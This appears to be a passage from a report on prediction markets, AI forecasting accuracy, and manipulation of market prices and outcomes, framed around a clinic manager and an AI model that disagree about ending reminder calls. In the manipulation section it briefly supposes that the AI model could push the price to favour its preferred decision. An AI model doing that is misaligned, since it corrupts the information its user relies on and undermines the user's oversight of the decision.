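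Clinton told the same outlet that accuracy wasn't really the point of the paper. Its evidence that the markets were inefficient is stronger. Identical contracts had different prices on different exchanges, and opportunities to profit from the gaps were most common in the final two weeks, when trading should have removed them. If one exchange charges $0.55 for a contract and another charges $0.62, at least one price is wrong, whoever wins. A user and an assistant who agree to accept "the market price" should therefore specify the exchange, and perhaps the time, in advance.

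### What a price of 70 cents has meant

Kalshi's claim about calibration does not hold for politics. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, analysed 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket up to the end of 2025. In Kalshi's political markets, prices differed from how often the predicted outcomes occurred by about 12 percentage points on average, compared with about 2 points or less in every other category.

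Le summarises each group of prices by a slope, b. Apart from a constant that captures any general lean towards yes or no, the actual odds of an event are the odds implied by its price, raised to the power b. Prices need no adjustment if b is 1, are too close to 50% if b is above 1, and are too extreme if b is below 1. For political contracts between two days and a week from closing, b was 1.83. A price of $0.70 implies odds of 7 to 3, or 2.33, and 2.33 to the power 1.83 is about 4.7, or a probability of about 83%. The other figures below are calculated the same way.

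| Kalshi contracts priced at $0.70 | Less than an hour left | Two days to a week left | More than a month left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 76% | 83% | 81% |
| Sports | 72% | 71% | 81% |
| Cryptocurrency prices | 70% | 72% | 76% |
| Weather | 64% | 73% | 76% |

The political pattern also appears on Polymarket. The individual figures are rough because thousands of trades may concern the same election, and Le estimates that about half of the variation between groups is noise. Correcting a price in this way requires a long record of similar questions, which exists for political prices a week ahead but not for reminder calls. A reader who sees a political price of $0.70 a week ahead will probably forecast better by moving the estimate up towards 80% than by reading the price as a 70% chance.

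### Long shots and distant events

Studies of gamblers have long found that they overpay for unlikely outcomes, a pattern called the favourite–longshot bias. The bias is severe on Kalshi, where Bürgi and colleagues found that people who bought contracts for less than 10 cents lost over 60% of their money, while those who bought contracts above 50 cents earned a small profit. If buyers of 5-cent contracts lose 60%, those contracts pay out about 2% of the time, ignoring fees. The bias may be shrinking, and studies of the Iowa markets did not find it.

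Polymarket's record is less clear. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026), in *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, analyzed 588 million trades and found that money spent on contracts priced below 10 cents lost 19.3 cents per dollar, although the margin of error includes zero. When they gave every contract equal weight, the loss was 6.3 cents. When they grouped related contracts, such as all the candidates in one election, and gave each group equal weight, buyers gained 4.1 cents. Groups with many contracts had worse results, so counting every contract separately makes longshot losses look more widespread than they are.

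In *Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?*, Akey, Grégoire and colleagues (2026) used the same record of trades and found Polymarket's prices accurate and unbiased on average. But according to *Time-Varying Favorite-Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* (2026), Akey and colleagues also found an especially large bias in weather markets.

Traders also seem to like betting that things will happen. *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets* (Bartlett and O'Hara, 2026) found in 41.6 million Kalshi trades that people bet too much on "yes" in markets that mostly settle "no". The wording of a contract could therefore affect its price. A clinic with enough traders could check this by running a second contract that pays if patients miss 15% or less and seeing whether the two prices add up to more than $1.

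Distant events have a further problem, which would exist even if every trader were perfectly rational. A bet ties up money that could earn interest elsewhere. Let p be the probability of the event, r the yearly return on other investments and T the number of years until settlement. A buyer pays the price m now and expects p later, so buying is worthwhile only if

m < p / (1 + r)^T.

A seller puts up 1 − m and expects 1 − p, so selling is worthwhile only if

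m > 1 − (1 − p) / (1 + r)^T.

Nobody has a reason to correct a price between these two limits. Suppose an event two years away has a probability of 0.01, and money earns 5% a year elsewhere. The price can then stay anywhere between about $0.009 and $0.102. If the probability is 0.99, the price can stay anywhere between about $0.898 and $0.991. In both cases the price can err much further toward 50% than away from it, and Le's long-range prices do err toward 50%. According to Bürgi and colleagues, Page and Clemen (2013) found the same pattern on the exchange Intrade, explained it by this kind of discounting, and found no significant bias close to settlement.

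An exchange can reduce the problem by paying interest on the money traders have tied up. For the clinic's contract, which settles after one quarter, the gap between the limits is only about 1 cent.

However, some disputes between an assistant and a user will be about rare or distant events. If the assistant puts the chance of a serious data breach within two years at 4% and the user puts it at 1%, they can't use a market price of 5 cents to determine who is right. Yet a breach could be so expensive that the right decision depends on whether the chance is 1% or 4%.

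### A few skilled traders

A small minority of traders may account for most of the accuracy of prediction market prices, which is usually credited to the wisdom of crowds. Gomez-Cram, in *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?*, describes the roughly 3% of Polymarket accounts that he and his colleagues classed as skilled. These accounts react first to news, and their trades predict both later prices and final outcomes. The majority produce most of the trading volume without making prices more accurate, and their losses fund the skilled minority's profits.

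Among 1.7 million accounts, some will look skilled through luck. To test for this, the researchers compared each account's results with what it would have earned if it had chosen its side of each trade at random. LeCompte reports in *Wisdom of a Few?* that 44% of the accounts they classed as skilled kept that status in later data. Luck alone would be expected to produce a figure closer to 3%. Some doubt remains because accounts that start to do worse may stop trading and so be missing from the later data. Akey and colleagues suspect that the modest persistence they found in traders' monthly results may reflect this kind of selection.

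Quantpedia's *Who Profits from Prediction Markets?* describes a study by Joshua Della Vedova in which more accurate traders weren't more profitable, usually because they bought after the price already reflected the news. By this account, much of the profit goes to traders who act early and wait for a good price.

Gomez-Cram and three colleagues also studied contracts on whether companies would report higher earnings than analysts had forecast. A day before the announcement, the markets were right 78% of the time and analysts 62%. But large US companies beat analysts' forecasts roughly three-quarters of the time, so someone who always said "yes" might have done nearly as well as the markets. Better evidence for the markets is that their prices helped predict how the companies' shares moved after the announcement, as Gomez-Cram, Guo and colleagues report in *Financial Prediction Markets*.

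If a market's accuracy depends on a few skilled bettors, it matters whether they take part. Brown and Yang tested this in *The Wisdom of Large and Small Crowds* using the Queen's Club tennis championships, which are held every summer and overlap every second year with a major football tournament that draws bettors away. Tennis prices were significantly less informative in those years. *Political Leanings in Web3 Betting* (2024) likewise found that Polymarket's political markets were more accurate when more separate accounts took part, though a higher volume of betting may have added noise.

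Having the right participants may matter more for accuracy than large sums of money. *Hypermind's Prediction Market Accuracy Is at Par With Polymarket and Kalshi* (Servan-Schreiber, 2026) reports that Hypermind, a much smaller play-money market that awards prizes, was as accurate as both exchanges over 1,141 questions in 12 years. The report is Hypermind's own, and its questions differed from the exchanges' questions, but the result fits the experiments on small, select crowds.

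### The questions nobody bets on

Dan Schwarz, who built Google's internal prediction market, asked in Asterisk (2026) how much of the betting on prediction markets produces useful information. He started with about 194,000 markets on Kalshi and Polymarket since January 2024, plus some older ones from Kalshi. He removed categories such as sports, cryptocurrency prices and celebrities, and used AI tools to sort the rest. This left 6,797 markets that might be useful, of which 5,703 had settled. Schwarz now runs a company that sells AI forecasts, which compete with prediction markets, but he says he has long been optimistic about these markets.

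He compared trading volume with accuracy 7, 30 and 90 days before settlement. Markets with more trading were more accurate only among those that lasted at least 90 days, about a quarter of the total. He found no significant relationship in shorter markets. He suggests that the busiest short markets may be on entertaining topics that attract badly informed traders, or that a few people may be placing very large bets. Both explanations fit the evidence from tennis and from Polymarket's political markets. The comparison can't show what would happen if more people traded on a given question, because busy and quiet markets cover different questions.

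The useful markets have not benefited much from the boom either. Their median volume fell from $81,000 around the 2024 election to $42,000 in early 2026, and accuracy has not improved since early 2025. People bet $1.25 billion on markets that help interpret economic news, but 85% of that was on US interest rates, which futures markets and professional economists already forecast. Schwarz found the 196 markets on tariffs, which drew $144 million in bets, more valuable, and he thinks they gave businesses new information.

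Prediction markets did badly on health questions. In 2021 Kalshi opened weekly markets on Covid cases and vaccinations, the sort of question that academic supporters of prediction markets had long recommended, but each market attracted only about $8,000. A contract on Germany exceeding 35,000 cases in a week at the end of December traded at 3% shortly before the Omicron variant arrived, and it paid out. Schwarz could find no hospital system or public health agency that had used the prices.

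Markets on climate and natural disasters also failed to attract traders, even though a study Schwarz cites found that a prediction market forecast the 2024 Atlantic hurricane season better than other methods. Technical questions about AI have drawn about $25 million in bets, but many of these markets are on which model will top a public popularity ranking that week. Schwarz doubts that anyone choosing a supplier would learn much from the results.

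### Which disputes resemble these questions

Some disputes between an assistant and its user are about events that busy public markets already cover. The clinic's manager may want to borrow money before interest rates rise, or to order a year's supply of gloves before a tariff takes effect. If the assistant disagrees about the rates or the tariff, they should look up the market price before they argue. They also need to read the contract's terms, because a tariff that takes effect in name but exempts medical supplies might settle the contract without answering their question. They should trust the price less if the event is far in the future or very unlikely.

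The reminder calls are different because the question interests nobody outside the clinic, and perhaps a dozen people know anything useful about it. No skilled outsider will spend an evening studying the booking log to win $30, and there are no careless gamblers to win more from. Most disagreements at work are like this, such as how long a software project will take or which of two job applicants will stay for a year. The accuracy of Polymarket's election prices is therefore very weak evidence of how accurate a market on any of them would be.

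The replication markets are a closer match to the clinic's situation. Their questions were narrow, and their traders were a small group of specialists whom the organisers had to pay to take part. Market prices were informative, but barely more so than the average of the same people's survey answers. The clinic would probably get most of the benefit of a market by asking the manager, the assistant and a few receptionists for private probabilities, and weighting them by past scores once those are available.

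A chain of 200 clinics could test the accuracy of its own prediction markets by asking the same question about every clinic each quarter. After a year it would have 800 outcomes, enough to check whether events priced at $0.70 happen about 70% of the time, and whether the prices predict better than assuming each clinic will repeat last year's result.

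## How well AI systems forecast, compared with people and with markets

A single clinic has too few quarters to learn whether its assistant forecasts better than its manager, so it has to rely on comparisons of AI systems with people elsewhere. Three tests from the second half of 2026 suggest that the best AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people, although none of them compared an AI with anyone like the clinic's manager.

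### The Metaculus Cup

Metaculus is a website where people publish probabilities for future events and receive scores for accuracy. Its Cup is open to both people and programs. Entrants get new topical questions each week and compete for $5,000 in prizes (Metaculus, 2026).

AI systems have moved up the rankings of this contest quickly. NDTV's *AI Beats Humans In Predicting Future At International Competition* (2025) reported that an AI from the start-up Mantic came eighth. In spring 2026, people took the first two places and an AI came third. In July, Alexander wrote at Astral Codex Ten that Metaculus forecasters gave an AI a 15% chance of winning the summer Cup. AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026) reported that AI systems took the top two places in September.

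A season of the Cup has only about fifty questions, so luck matters a lot. Partway through the summer, only two people and two AIs from the spring top ten were in the top ten again. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) compares the Cup to an exhibition match, even though he works with Preseen, whose AI came third in the spring.

### Ten professionals against ten bots

Metaculus also runs a stricter comparison between ten professional forecasters and the ten bots that did best on a separate set of questions that season. Both teams forecast the same events before anyone knows the outcome, and the bots can't see the professionals' forecasts. On a yes-or-no question, each team's forecast is the median of its members' forecasts. The bots' score is

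100 × [ln(bots' probability for what happened) − ln(professionals' probability for what happened)],

which is the logarithmic rule with b = 100.

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that professional forecasters led the bot team by an average of 0.26 points per question in summer 2026. If the professionals had given the actual outcome a probability of 0.700, a bot team that far behind would have given it 0.698. A year earlier the gap was 20 points, which corresponds to the bots giving 0.57 when the professionals gave 0.70.

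Either team could be somewhat better than the other, because the summer result's p-value of 0.935 implies a margin of error of about 6 points either way. Professionals also took the top four places when Wilson ranked everyone individually.

Metaculus found that the professionals did better than the bots on 64% of the questions in the spring round, which the professionals won by 1.25 points. The average scores were close because the bots won some of the other questions by large margins. The professionals' lead therefore looks larger when measured by questions won than by total score.

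### ForecastBench

The term "superforecaster" comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who is president of the Forecasting Research Institute. The institute's benchmark, ForecastBench, takes half of its questions from data series such as share prices, and half from prediction markets and forecasting sites. It converts a Brier score B, adjusted for the difficulty of the questions, into an index:

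(1 − √B) × 100.

Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, compares forecasters on a scale where always answering 0.50 scores 50 and being certain and right every time scores 100. A typical superforecaster scores 68.9, and the best specialised AI systems score 68.8. Someone who gave a probability of 0.689 to everything that happened, and 0.311 to everything that didn't, would also score 68.9. Ordinary people scored 62.8, and language models with no special preparation scored just over 61.

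In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found several AI systems statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The top system, from Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for current information and collects forecasts from several models. Another model then weighs their reasoning and produces the final forecast.

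ForecastBench's main weakness is that the superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024, on different questions. The institute adjusts for difficulty but warns that this adjustment becomes less reliable over time. *Not So Fast*, by Good Judgment, a company that sells human forecasts, adds that the superforecasters worked largely alone, although they normally discuss questions and revise their answers. Both objections are fair, but the Metaculus comparison avoids the first and still came out almost level.

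Our manager probably isn't a superforecaster, so the comparison with ordinary people matters more to the clinic. The best AI systems beat ordinary people by six points, but a language model on its own does slightly worse. Alexander (2026) estimates in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are only about six months behind the specialised systems. The clinic still needs to know which kind of system produced the 0.80 and whether it did any research first.

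### Whether AI will go far beyond the best people

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whom Alexander quotes, predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections. They think that much of the remaining error is unavoidable and that the best people are already close to the limit. For example, if an event really has a 70% chance of happening, the best possible forecast is 0.70, which has an expected Brier score of

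0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21.

No amount of intelligence can improve on that without new information about the event.

Alexander expects AI to keep improving past the human level, though he admits he has found no decisive refutation of the opposing argument. In July he thought the answer would start to become clear within a year. So far the evidence fits both views, since both allow AI to catch up with the best people. The bots' improvement between the spring and summer Metaculus rounds was too small to distinguish continued progress from a plateau (p = 0.784).

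De Neufville gives a good reason to doubt that people are near the limit of forecasting accuracy. He used to think that forecasting depended on judgement that AI lacked, but he now thinks people often use judgement because they don't have time for a proper analysis. An AI can do in half an hour what would take him a week. For one Cup question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic, which few human forecasters would have got as far as doing. Accuracy still has a limit, because more research can't reveal what nobody yet knows.

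### When the assistant disagrees with a market

ForecastBench usually shows entrants the current market price or crowd forecast for its market questions. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that 442 of 527 entrants did significantly worse than the market price they had been shown. None demonstrably beat that price once Dominus allowed for the chance that a few of so many entrants would get lucky.

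On market questions, the benchmark's own plain models scored 51.5 without seeing the market price, barely better than always answering 0.50. They scored 68.1 when they were given the price, but would have scored 70.9 if they had repeated it as their forecast.

The test is a little harsh because it compares forecasts with the market price on the day they were due, while entrants saw the price from ten days earlier. Even when Dominus used the earlier price, 204 of the 273 entries on the public leaderboard did no better than an entry that copied the market price would have.

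Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to beating the market. Each would have passed the test if Dominus had examined no other forecaster. Dominus thinks it is fair to judge each result on its own because other people had already singled out these two. That argument is only partly convincing for Cassi's system, because the institute had singled it out for scoring well on many of the same questions.

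AI systems have nevertheless made money from markets. The founder of one start-up told Alexander that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. He didn't expect to repeat this, because the AI had already taken most of the easy profits. His success is compatible with Dominus's results because a trader can choose the few contracts whose prices look wrong, while a benchmark entrant has to forecast every question.

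An AI forecast can be useful even if it is no more accurate than the market price. *AI Forecasting is Quietly Reaching Human Expert Level* describes a system from the investment firm Bridgewater that was less accurate than busy markets. Combining its forecasts with the latest prices produced more accurate forecasts than the prices alone.

Suppose a busy market puts the chance of a tariff on medical gloves at 0.55 and the clinic's assistant puts it at 0.80. The manager should start from 0.55 and move towards 0.80 only as far as the assistant's record justifies. To judge that, the clinic could take earlier questions on which the assistant and a market disagreed, and work out which weighted average of their forecasts would have scored best. If the best average gave the assistant a quarter of the weight, the new estimate would be about 0.61. Without such a record, the manager should use the market's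 number.

The assistant should also say whether it looked at the market price before forecasting, because if it relied heavily on the price, its agreement with the market gives the manager no new information. Good Judgment describes a *Financial Times* test in which an AI did as well as the market at forecasting US interest-rate decisions, but the AI's own explanations showed that it had relied heavily on market-based trackers.

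### Forecasting well and knowing the facts

An assistant can forecast well and still state false facts with confidence. The testing firm Artificial Analysis asks models factual questions and lets them decline to answer. Of the questions a model doesn't answer correctly, the firm reports the share it answered wrongly instead of declining. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reports 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) reports 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

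Suppose two models can each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly without guessing. If the first guesses on 59% of the other 40, it will give about 84 answers, and 28% of them will be wrong. If the second guesses on 4% of the other 40, it will give about 62 answers, and only 3% of them will be wrong. A user can rely on the second model's answers far more, even though it has no more knowledge than the first.

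Forecasting tests don't directly measure whether an AI system has its facts right, because nobody can look up the outcome in advance and a forecaster can express doubt by moving towards 0.50. But wrong facts can still make a forecast worse. If an assistant gives a clinic manager a probability of 0.80 because it recalls, perhaps wrongly, that missed appointments doubled at similar clinics after they ended reminder calls, the manager should ask for the source before discussing the probability.

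### Several models can share one mistake

Agreement between AI models is weak confirmation of a forecast if the models tend to make the same errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) tested three older models, made by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, on 568 Metaculus questions that had already closed. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among people. At that correlation, a manager who distrusts the assistant's forecast would learn very little by asking two more models.

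Part of the correlation comes from how Spiro measured error, as the forecast minus the outcome. Two forecasters who always said 0.50 would have perfectly correlated errors even if they had never seen the same information. But the three models did share a bias, as they all tended to overestimate the chance that events would happen. Spiro suggests that they may make similar errors because they were trained on much of the same text, went through similar training with human feedback, and have similar architectures.

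Models also share mistakes about facts. When several models got a question about Colombian law wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average, according to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but correct models were often outvoted.

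A model's confidence doesn't reliably reveal the errors it shares with other models. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) examined 15 difficult science questions that both GPT-4.1 and a small Claude model got wrong. The two models chose the same wrong option on 10 of them, about twice as often as chance would predict. The study found that models tended to be confident when they made the same mistake.

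Combining several models' answers can help a little. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* had three models vote on how markets should settle. Each model was right about 82% of the time. A majority vote would have been right about 91% of the time if their errors had been independent, but it improved accuracy by only about one percentage point. In the spring Metaculus round, the best bot trailed the professionals by 4.5 points, while teams of two to ten bots trailed by around 2. Adding weaker bots widened the gap, and in the summer a team of all 274 bots trailed by 12 points.

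The clinic would therefore learn more from a receptionist who has listened to the reminder calls than from a third language model. If it does consult another model, it should choose one with a good record and give it different evidence.

### Distant, unprecedented and conditional questions

Most of the questions in these tests are settled within months, so the results are much weaker evidence of how well AI can forecast over decades. Alexander asked two AI systems whether Americans would catch half as many colds by 2040, and they gave probabilities of 7% and 8.8%. A human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%. The agreement is mildly reassuring, but nobody will be able to score these forecasts for years.

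Even short-range forecasts can fail when there are few useful precedents. According to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters in summer 2026 gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous math problems, that year. AI had solved one by November. He says forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year, so an assistant's good record on elections may not carry over to a dispute about what AI will be able to do.

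The clinic's dispute is difficult for a different reason, because the manager's question is conditional: how many appointments will patients miss if the calls stop? Alexander reports that about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts he spoke to in November expected gradual improvement but thought AI was still behind the best people.

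The institute is also using Freeciv, a strategy game, to study forecasts of cause and effect. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what happens. The clinic can't replay its quarter, and if it has always made the calls, it has no record of a quarter without them. The manager should therefore trust the 0.80 less than the assistant's record on ordinary questions would suggest.

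### What only the user knows

The manager may also know something that the assistant doesn't. Suppose one of the nurses already rings the most forgetful patients but never records it in the booking system. The assistant's 0.80 doesn't reflect those calls, and neither would a forecast from a better model with the same records.

The fact would still have to be strong evidence to change the decision. To lower the estimate from 0.80 (odds of 4 to 1) to the clinic's threshold of 0.40 (2 to 3), the nurse's calls would have to be six times as likely in a clinic where patients will turn up as in one where they won't. If they were only twice as likely, the estimate would fall to 0.67 and the calls would still be worth keeping.

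The manager should tell the assistant about the nurse and ask for a new forecast, without mentioning the 0.30, so that any change reflects the new fact and not deference. If the forecast drops to 0.45, that fact accounts for most of their disagreement. If it stays near 0.80, the manager can ask why the nurse's calls made so little difference.

The manager may know things that are hard to put into words, such as a sense of which patients come only because someone phones them. De Neufville's argument that analysis can replace this kind of judgement is weaker here than for elections, because nobody has published anything about these patients. The clinic could test the manager's judgement by recording the assistant's forecast, letting the manager adjust it, and scoring both versions over many questions.

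If the manager and the assistant bet against each other, the manager would have a reason not to mention the nurse until after the trade, because the assistant might no longer pay $0.55 with that information. If the clinic instead pays each of them based on their own score, the manager loses nothing by sharing the information first.

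## Manipulating the price or the outcome

Paying the manager by score encourages honesty only if the manager cares about the score. A manager who badly wants to end the reminder calls may care more about the decision. Because any price below 0.40 ends the calls, the manager could sell contracts at a loss until the price falls below that threshold. Once the calls have stopped, the manager could also phone forgetful patients privately, so that the bet pays off and the decision looks right. The assistant could use similar tactics to favour keeping the calls.

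### Paying for a false price

Suppose the manager privately puts the probability at 0.60, which would justify keeping the calls, but pushes the price from 0.60 down to 0.35. With Hanson's market maker and b = 100, this trade loses $54 if patients miss more than 15% of appointments and gains $49 if they don't. By the manager's own estimate, the average loss is

0.6 × 54 − 0.4 × 49 ≈ $13.

Anyone who moves the price back to 0.60 makes the opposite trade and, if 0.60 is right, gains $13 on average. The usual defence of prediction markets is that a manipulator loses money to whoever corrects the price, so manipulation attracts better-informed traders.

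Hanson and Oprea (2009), in *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy*, turned this argument into a mathematical model. Their manipulator wants the price to be close to a target that the other traders don't know. These traders correct for the manipulation they expect, so the average target has no effect on the price. If everyone expects the manipulator to lower the price by ten points, they add ten points back. They can't correct for manipulation they don't expect, but the more unpredictable the manipulator is, the more a well-informed trader can earn. This gives more traders a reason to become informed, and the price can be more accurate on average than it would be without the manipulator.

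The model applies only if some traders could find out the truth and would do so for the money. At the clinic they would earn $13, and the person who knows most about the patients may be the one pushing the price. If missing more than 15% of appointments would cost the clinic $10,000, and the true probability of that without the calls is 0.60, stopping the calls costs $6,000 on average, while keeping them costs $4,000. By spending $13, the manager costs the clinic an average of $2,000. To make the push cost the manager $2,000 as well, the clinic would have to raise b to about 15,500 and risk nearly $11,000 on the market, which is more than the loss it is trying to avoid.

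### Attacks in laboratories and elections

Laboratory experiments on manipulation have had mixed results. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) describes a 2006 study by Hanson, Oprea and Porter in which other traders anticipated the manipulators' biased orders and discounted them, so prices stayed accurate. But in *Affecting policy by manipulating prediction markets*, Deck, Lin and Porter (2010) found that manipulators with plenty of money and no aim except manipulation could destroy a market's ability to pool information and mislead people who relied on it. The manipulators mainly affected completed trades, while open offers to buy and sell remained informative. That wouldn't help the clinic, because an automated market maker's quoted price is wherever the last trade left it.

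Real election markets have usually recovered quickly from manipulation. Rhode and Strumpf (2006), in *Manipulating Political Stock Markets*, examined every trade made over six weeks in the main market on the 2004 US presidential election at the exchange TradeSports. On the afternoon of 15 October, George W. Bush's price fell from 54 to 10, on a scale of 0 to 100, in three minutes. In an ordinary three-minute period it moved by less than a tenth of a point. TradeSports confirmed that a single investor's trades had caused the drop. Three minutes after the attack ended, the price was statistically indistinguishable from its earlier level. An attack in September lowered the price by 13 points, and the effect lasted about 45 minutes.

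The October trader would have lost more than 10% of the money by buying the contracts back straight away. But the attack involved only about $20,000 and received wide press coverage, at a time when a full-page advertisement in the *Wall Street Journal* cost $200,000, so it may have been an inexpensive way to get publicity, if that was the aim. Anyone who acts on a market price can reduce the risk of being misled by such an attack by using an average over several days instead of the price at one moment.

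Rhode and Strumpf also studied election betting in New York between 1880 and 1944. In 1916, people bet the equivalent of $158 million in 2000 dollars, more than twice what the campaigns spent. Party operatives bet openly on their own races, and their opponents often accused them of doing so to make a weak candidate look strong. After these alleged attempts, prices returned to near their earlier level within days. In an experiment of their own, Rhode and Strumpf placed random bets on the 2000 election in the Iowa Electronic Markets. These bets made up about 2% of all trading, and prices typically recovered in a few hours.

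*How manipulable are prediction markets?* (Rasooly and Rozzi, 2025) points out a weakness in the historical evidence. Nobody knows what the price would have been without the attack, so a price that returns to 54 might otherwise have risen to 57. Rothschild and Sethi's study of an apparent attempt to manipulate betting on the 2012 presidential election has the same problem. The Iowa experiment avoids it because the bets were chosen at random, but there were only 15 of them, in two closely related markets.

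It can also be hard to tell whether a large bet is manipulation. In October 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that a mysterious $30 million wave of bets on Donald Trump had moved Polymarket's price. Someone trying to create an impression of momentum would have bet like this, but so would someone who had good private information or was just very confident. The bets paid off when Trump won, but one win isn't enough to tell which explanation was right.

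### Prices that stayed wrong

Rasooly and Rozzi ran a much larger experiment on Manifold, where people bet play money that they could convert into charitable donations. Between December 2023 and April 2024, they randomly assigned 817 markets to three groups. They pushed the price up by five percentage points in one group, pushed it down by five in another, and left the third alone. The average prices in the two groups they had pushed were then ten points apart. The gap was still 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60 days.

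The experimenters had no information to convey, so these prices were wrong for no reason at all. Recovery depended on the kind of market.

| Feature of the market | Share of the push gone after a week, if the market had more of it | If it had less |
|---|---|---|
| A matching question on Metaculus (yes or no) | 47% | 23% |
| Trading in the previous 24 hours | 51% | 19% |
| Number of traders | 33% | 17% |
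| Total trading so far | 31% | 19% |

Only the difference for recent trading is statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and the researchers didn't choose at random which markets were busy. But the pattern fits their model of how traders respond. Suppose that traders revise their beliefs in the light of the price, according to

new belief = λ × price + (1 − λ) × old belief,

where λ is a number between 0 and 1. If λ is 0.4, a trader who believed 0.50 and then sees a price of 0.55 moves to 0.52, and so has less reason to push the price back. If λ is 1, traders believe whatever the price implies and never correct it. A forecast on another site gives them something else to go by. Even when λ is 0, prices may not recover fully, because cautious traders won't risk enough money. In a simulation with 11 such traders, the price recovered only about 40% of the way.

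The TradeSports attacker faced a market with more than $15 million in trades, and moved the price so far and fast, without any news, that everybody could see something was wrong. The Manifold markets averaged 27 traders, and a five-point move there looked like an ordinary change of opinion. Rasooly and Rozzi also excluded any market that would have cost more than about $2 to move, so their results don't show how long a false price would last on a large exchange. They suspect that an expensive manipulation might last longer there, because it costs more to undo and looks more like informed trading, but nobody has tested this.

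Real money alone didn't stop manipulation from affecting prices. In a follow-up with a currency that traders could exchange for dollars, Rasooly and Rozzi moved 110 prices by four points, at an average cost of $15.72. The gap between prices in the two groups narrowed, perhaps faster than before, but it was still there on each of the six days for which they had full data.

The clinic's market would have few traders, little activity and no other forecast to compare it with. In 2003, when the US government was planning a market on events in the Middle East, the economist Joseph Stiglitz warned that manipulation could create false security or false alarm, particularly if few people took part. His warning applies more to the clinic's market than to one on a presidential election.

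A manipulator can also make a quiet market look busy by wash trading, which means trading with oneself. People alleged this kind of trading in the old New York markets. On an ordinary exchange, someone with two accounts can sell from one to the other at $0.35, and others will see a trade at that price although no money has changed owners. With Hanson's market maker, a trader can buy 100 contracts, immediately sell them back for the same total, and repeat this without losing money unless the market charges a fee. The clinic should therefore count the independent people who have traded and ignore the volume.

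### When the only other trader is the opponent

A two-party bet has no outside trader to correct a false price. The assistant can trade the price back toward its own estimate of 0.80, and if that estimate is sincere, it expects to profit from doing so. But the closing price depends on who trades last or has more money.

A weighted average of the two forecasts is harder to manipulate. With equal weights, the honest forecasts of 0.30 and 0.80 average 0.55, and even if the manager reported 0, the average would fall only to the threshold of 0.40. A false report can also reduce the manager's later influence. If patients stay away, a manager who reported 0.30 would have a weight of 0.27 in the next dispute, while one who reported 0.05 would have 0.06. That should deter a manager who expects many more disputes, but not one who cares only about this decision.

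Fear of manipulation can also do harm. Choo, Kaplan and Zultan (2021), in *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets*, ran an experiment in which managers could base their decisions on a market. When the market contained manipulators, the managers underused the information in its prices. When they suspected manipulation, they lost trust in the market and chose worse policies, even if nobody was manipulating it. So a clinic owner who knows that the manager and the assistant both want to win may ignore an informative price.

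### Changing the event

A trader who can change the event can profit without deceiving anyone about its probability. In February 2026 Polymarket launched a contract that pays $1 if the price of Bitcoin is higher at the end of a five-minute window than at the start. Someone who holds these contracts can buy Bitcoin itself in the last few seconds, and if that lifts the price just above its starting point, all the contracts pay. Dai and his co-authors looked for such trades on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange.

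After the launch, the net flow of orders on Binance in the final ten seconds of each window rose by about half. The increase was nearly four times as large in windows where the odds were close to 50-50 just before the end, when pushing the price was most likely to change the outcome. About a quarter of the price movement in these close windows reversed within ten seconds, whereas a move caused by real news about Bitcoin should have lasted.

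Dai and colleagues then singled out about 1,600 windows with unusually large late orders. In these windows, a side with a 90% to 100% chance of winning lost 34% of the time when the late orders went against it, compared with 1% in normal windows. They classed 821 of the roughly 243,000 accounts as manipulators, and these accounts made $8.2 million in the suspicious windows over two months. Ordinary traders lost $7.6 million.

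Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. A large late order moves the price whatever the buyer's motive, so upsets should be more common in those windows anyway. The researchers also identified manipulators by their profits, without observing their intent. The best evidence comes from a change Polymarket made in August, a few weeks after Bloomberg reported on the study. It began settling the contract on an average price, and soon set the averaging period to the last 60 seconds, so a ten-second push had only a sixth of its former effect. The surge in late orders largely disappeared. Accounts that the same method identified as manipulators made $7.4 million in the 79 days before the change and $8,000 in an equally long period after it. Accounts chosen for their past profits would probably have done worse later anyway, but hardly by that much.

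Bettors who can't change the event may try to change the record of it. *Gamblers trying to win a bet on Polymarket are vowing to kill* (Fabian, 2026) describes what happened after Fabian reported in the *Times of Israel* that an Iranian missile had hit open ground near Jerusalem on 10 March. People had bet more than $14 million on whether Iran would strike Israel that day, and under the contract's rules an intercepted missile didn't count. Strangers asked Fabian to say that only fragments had fallen. They circulated a forged email in which he agreed, and one bettor offered another journalist a share of the winnings for persuading him. Then someone threatened Fabian and described his family, saying the report would cost bettors $900,000. The Washington Post reviewed one of the threatening messages for a story carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Fabian didn't change the report. Polymarket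 condemned the threats and said it had banned the accounts involved.

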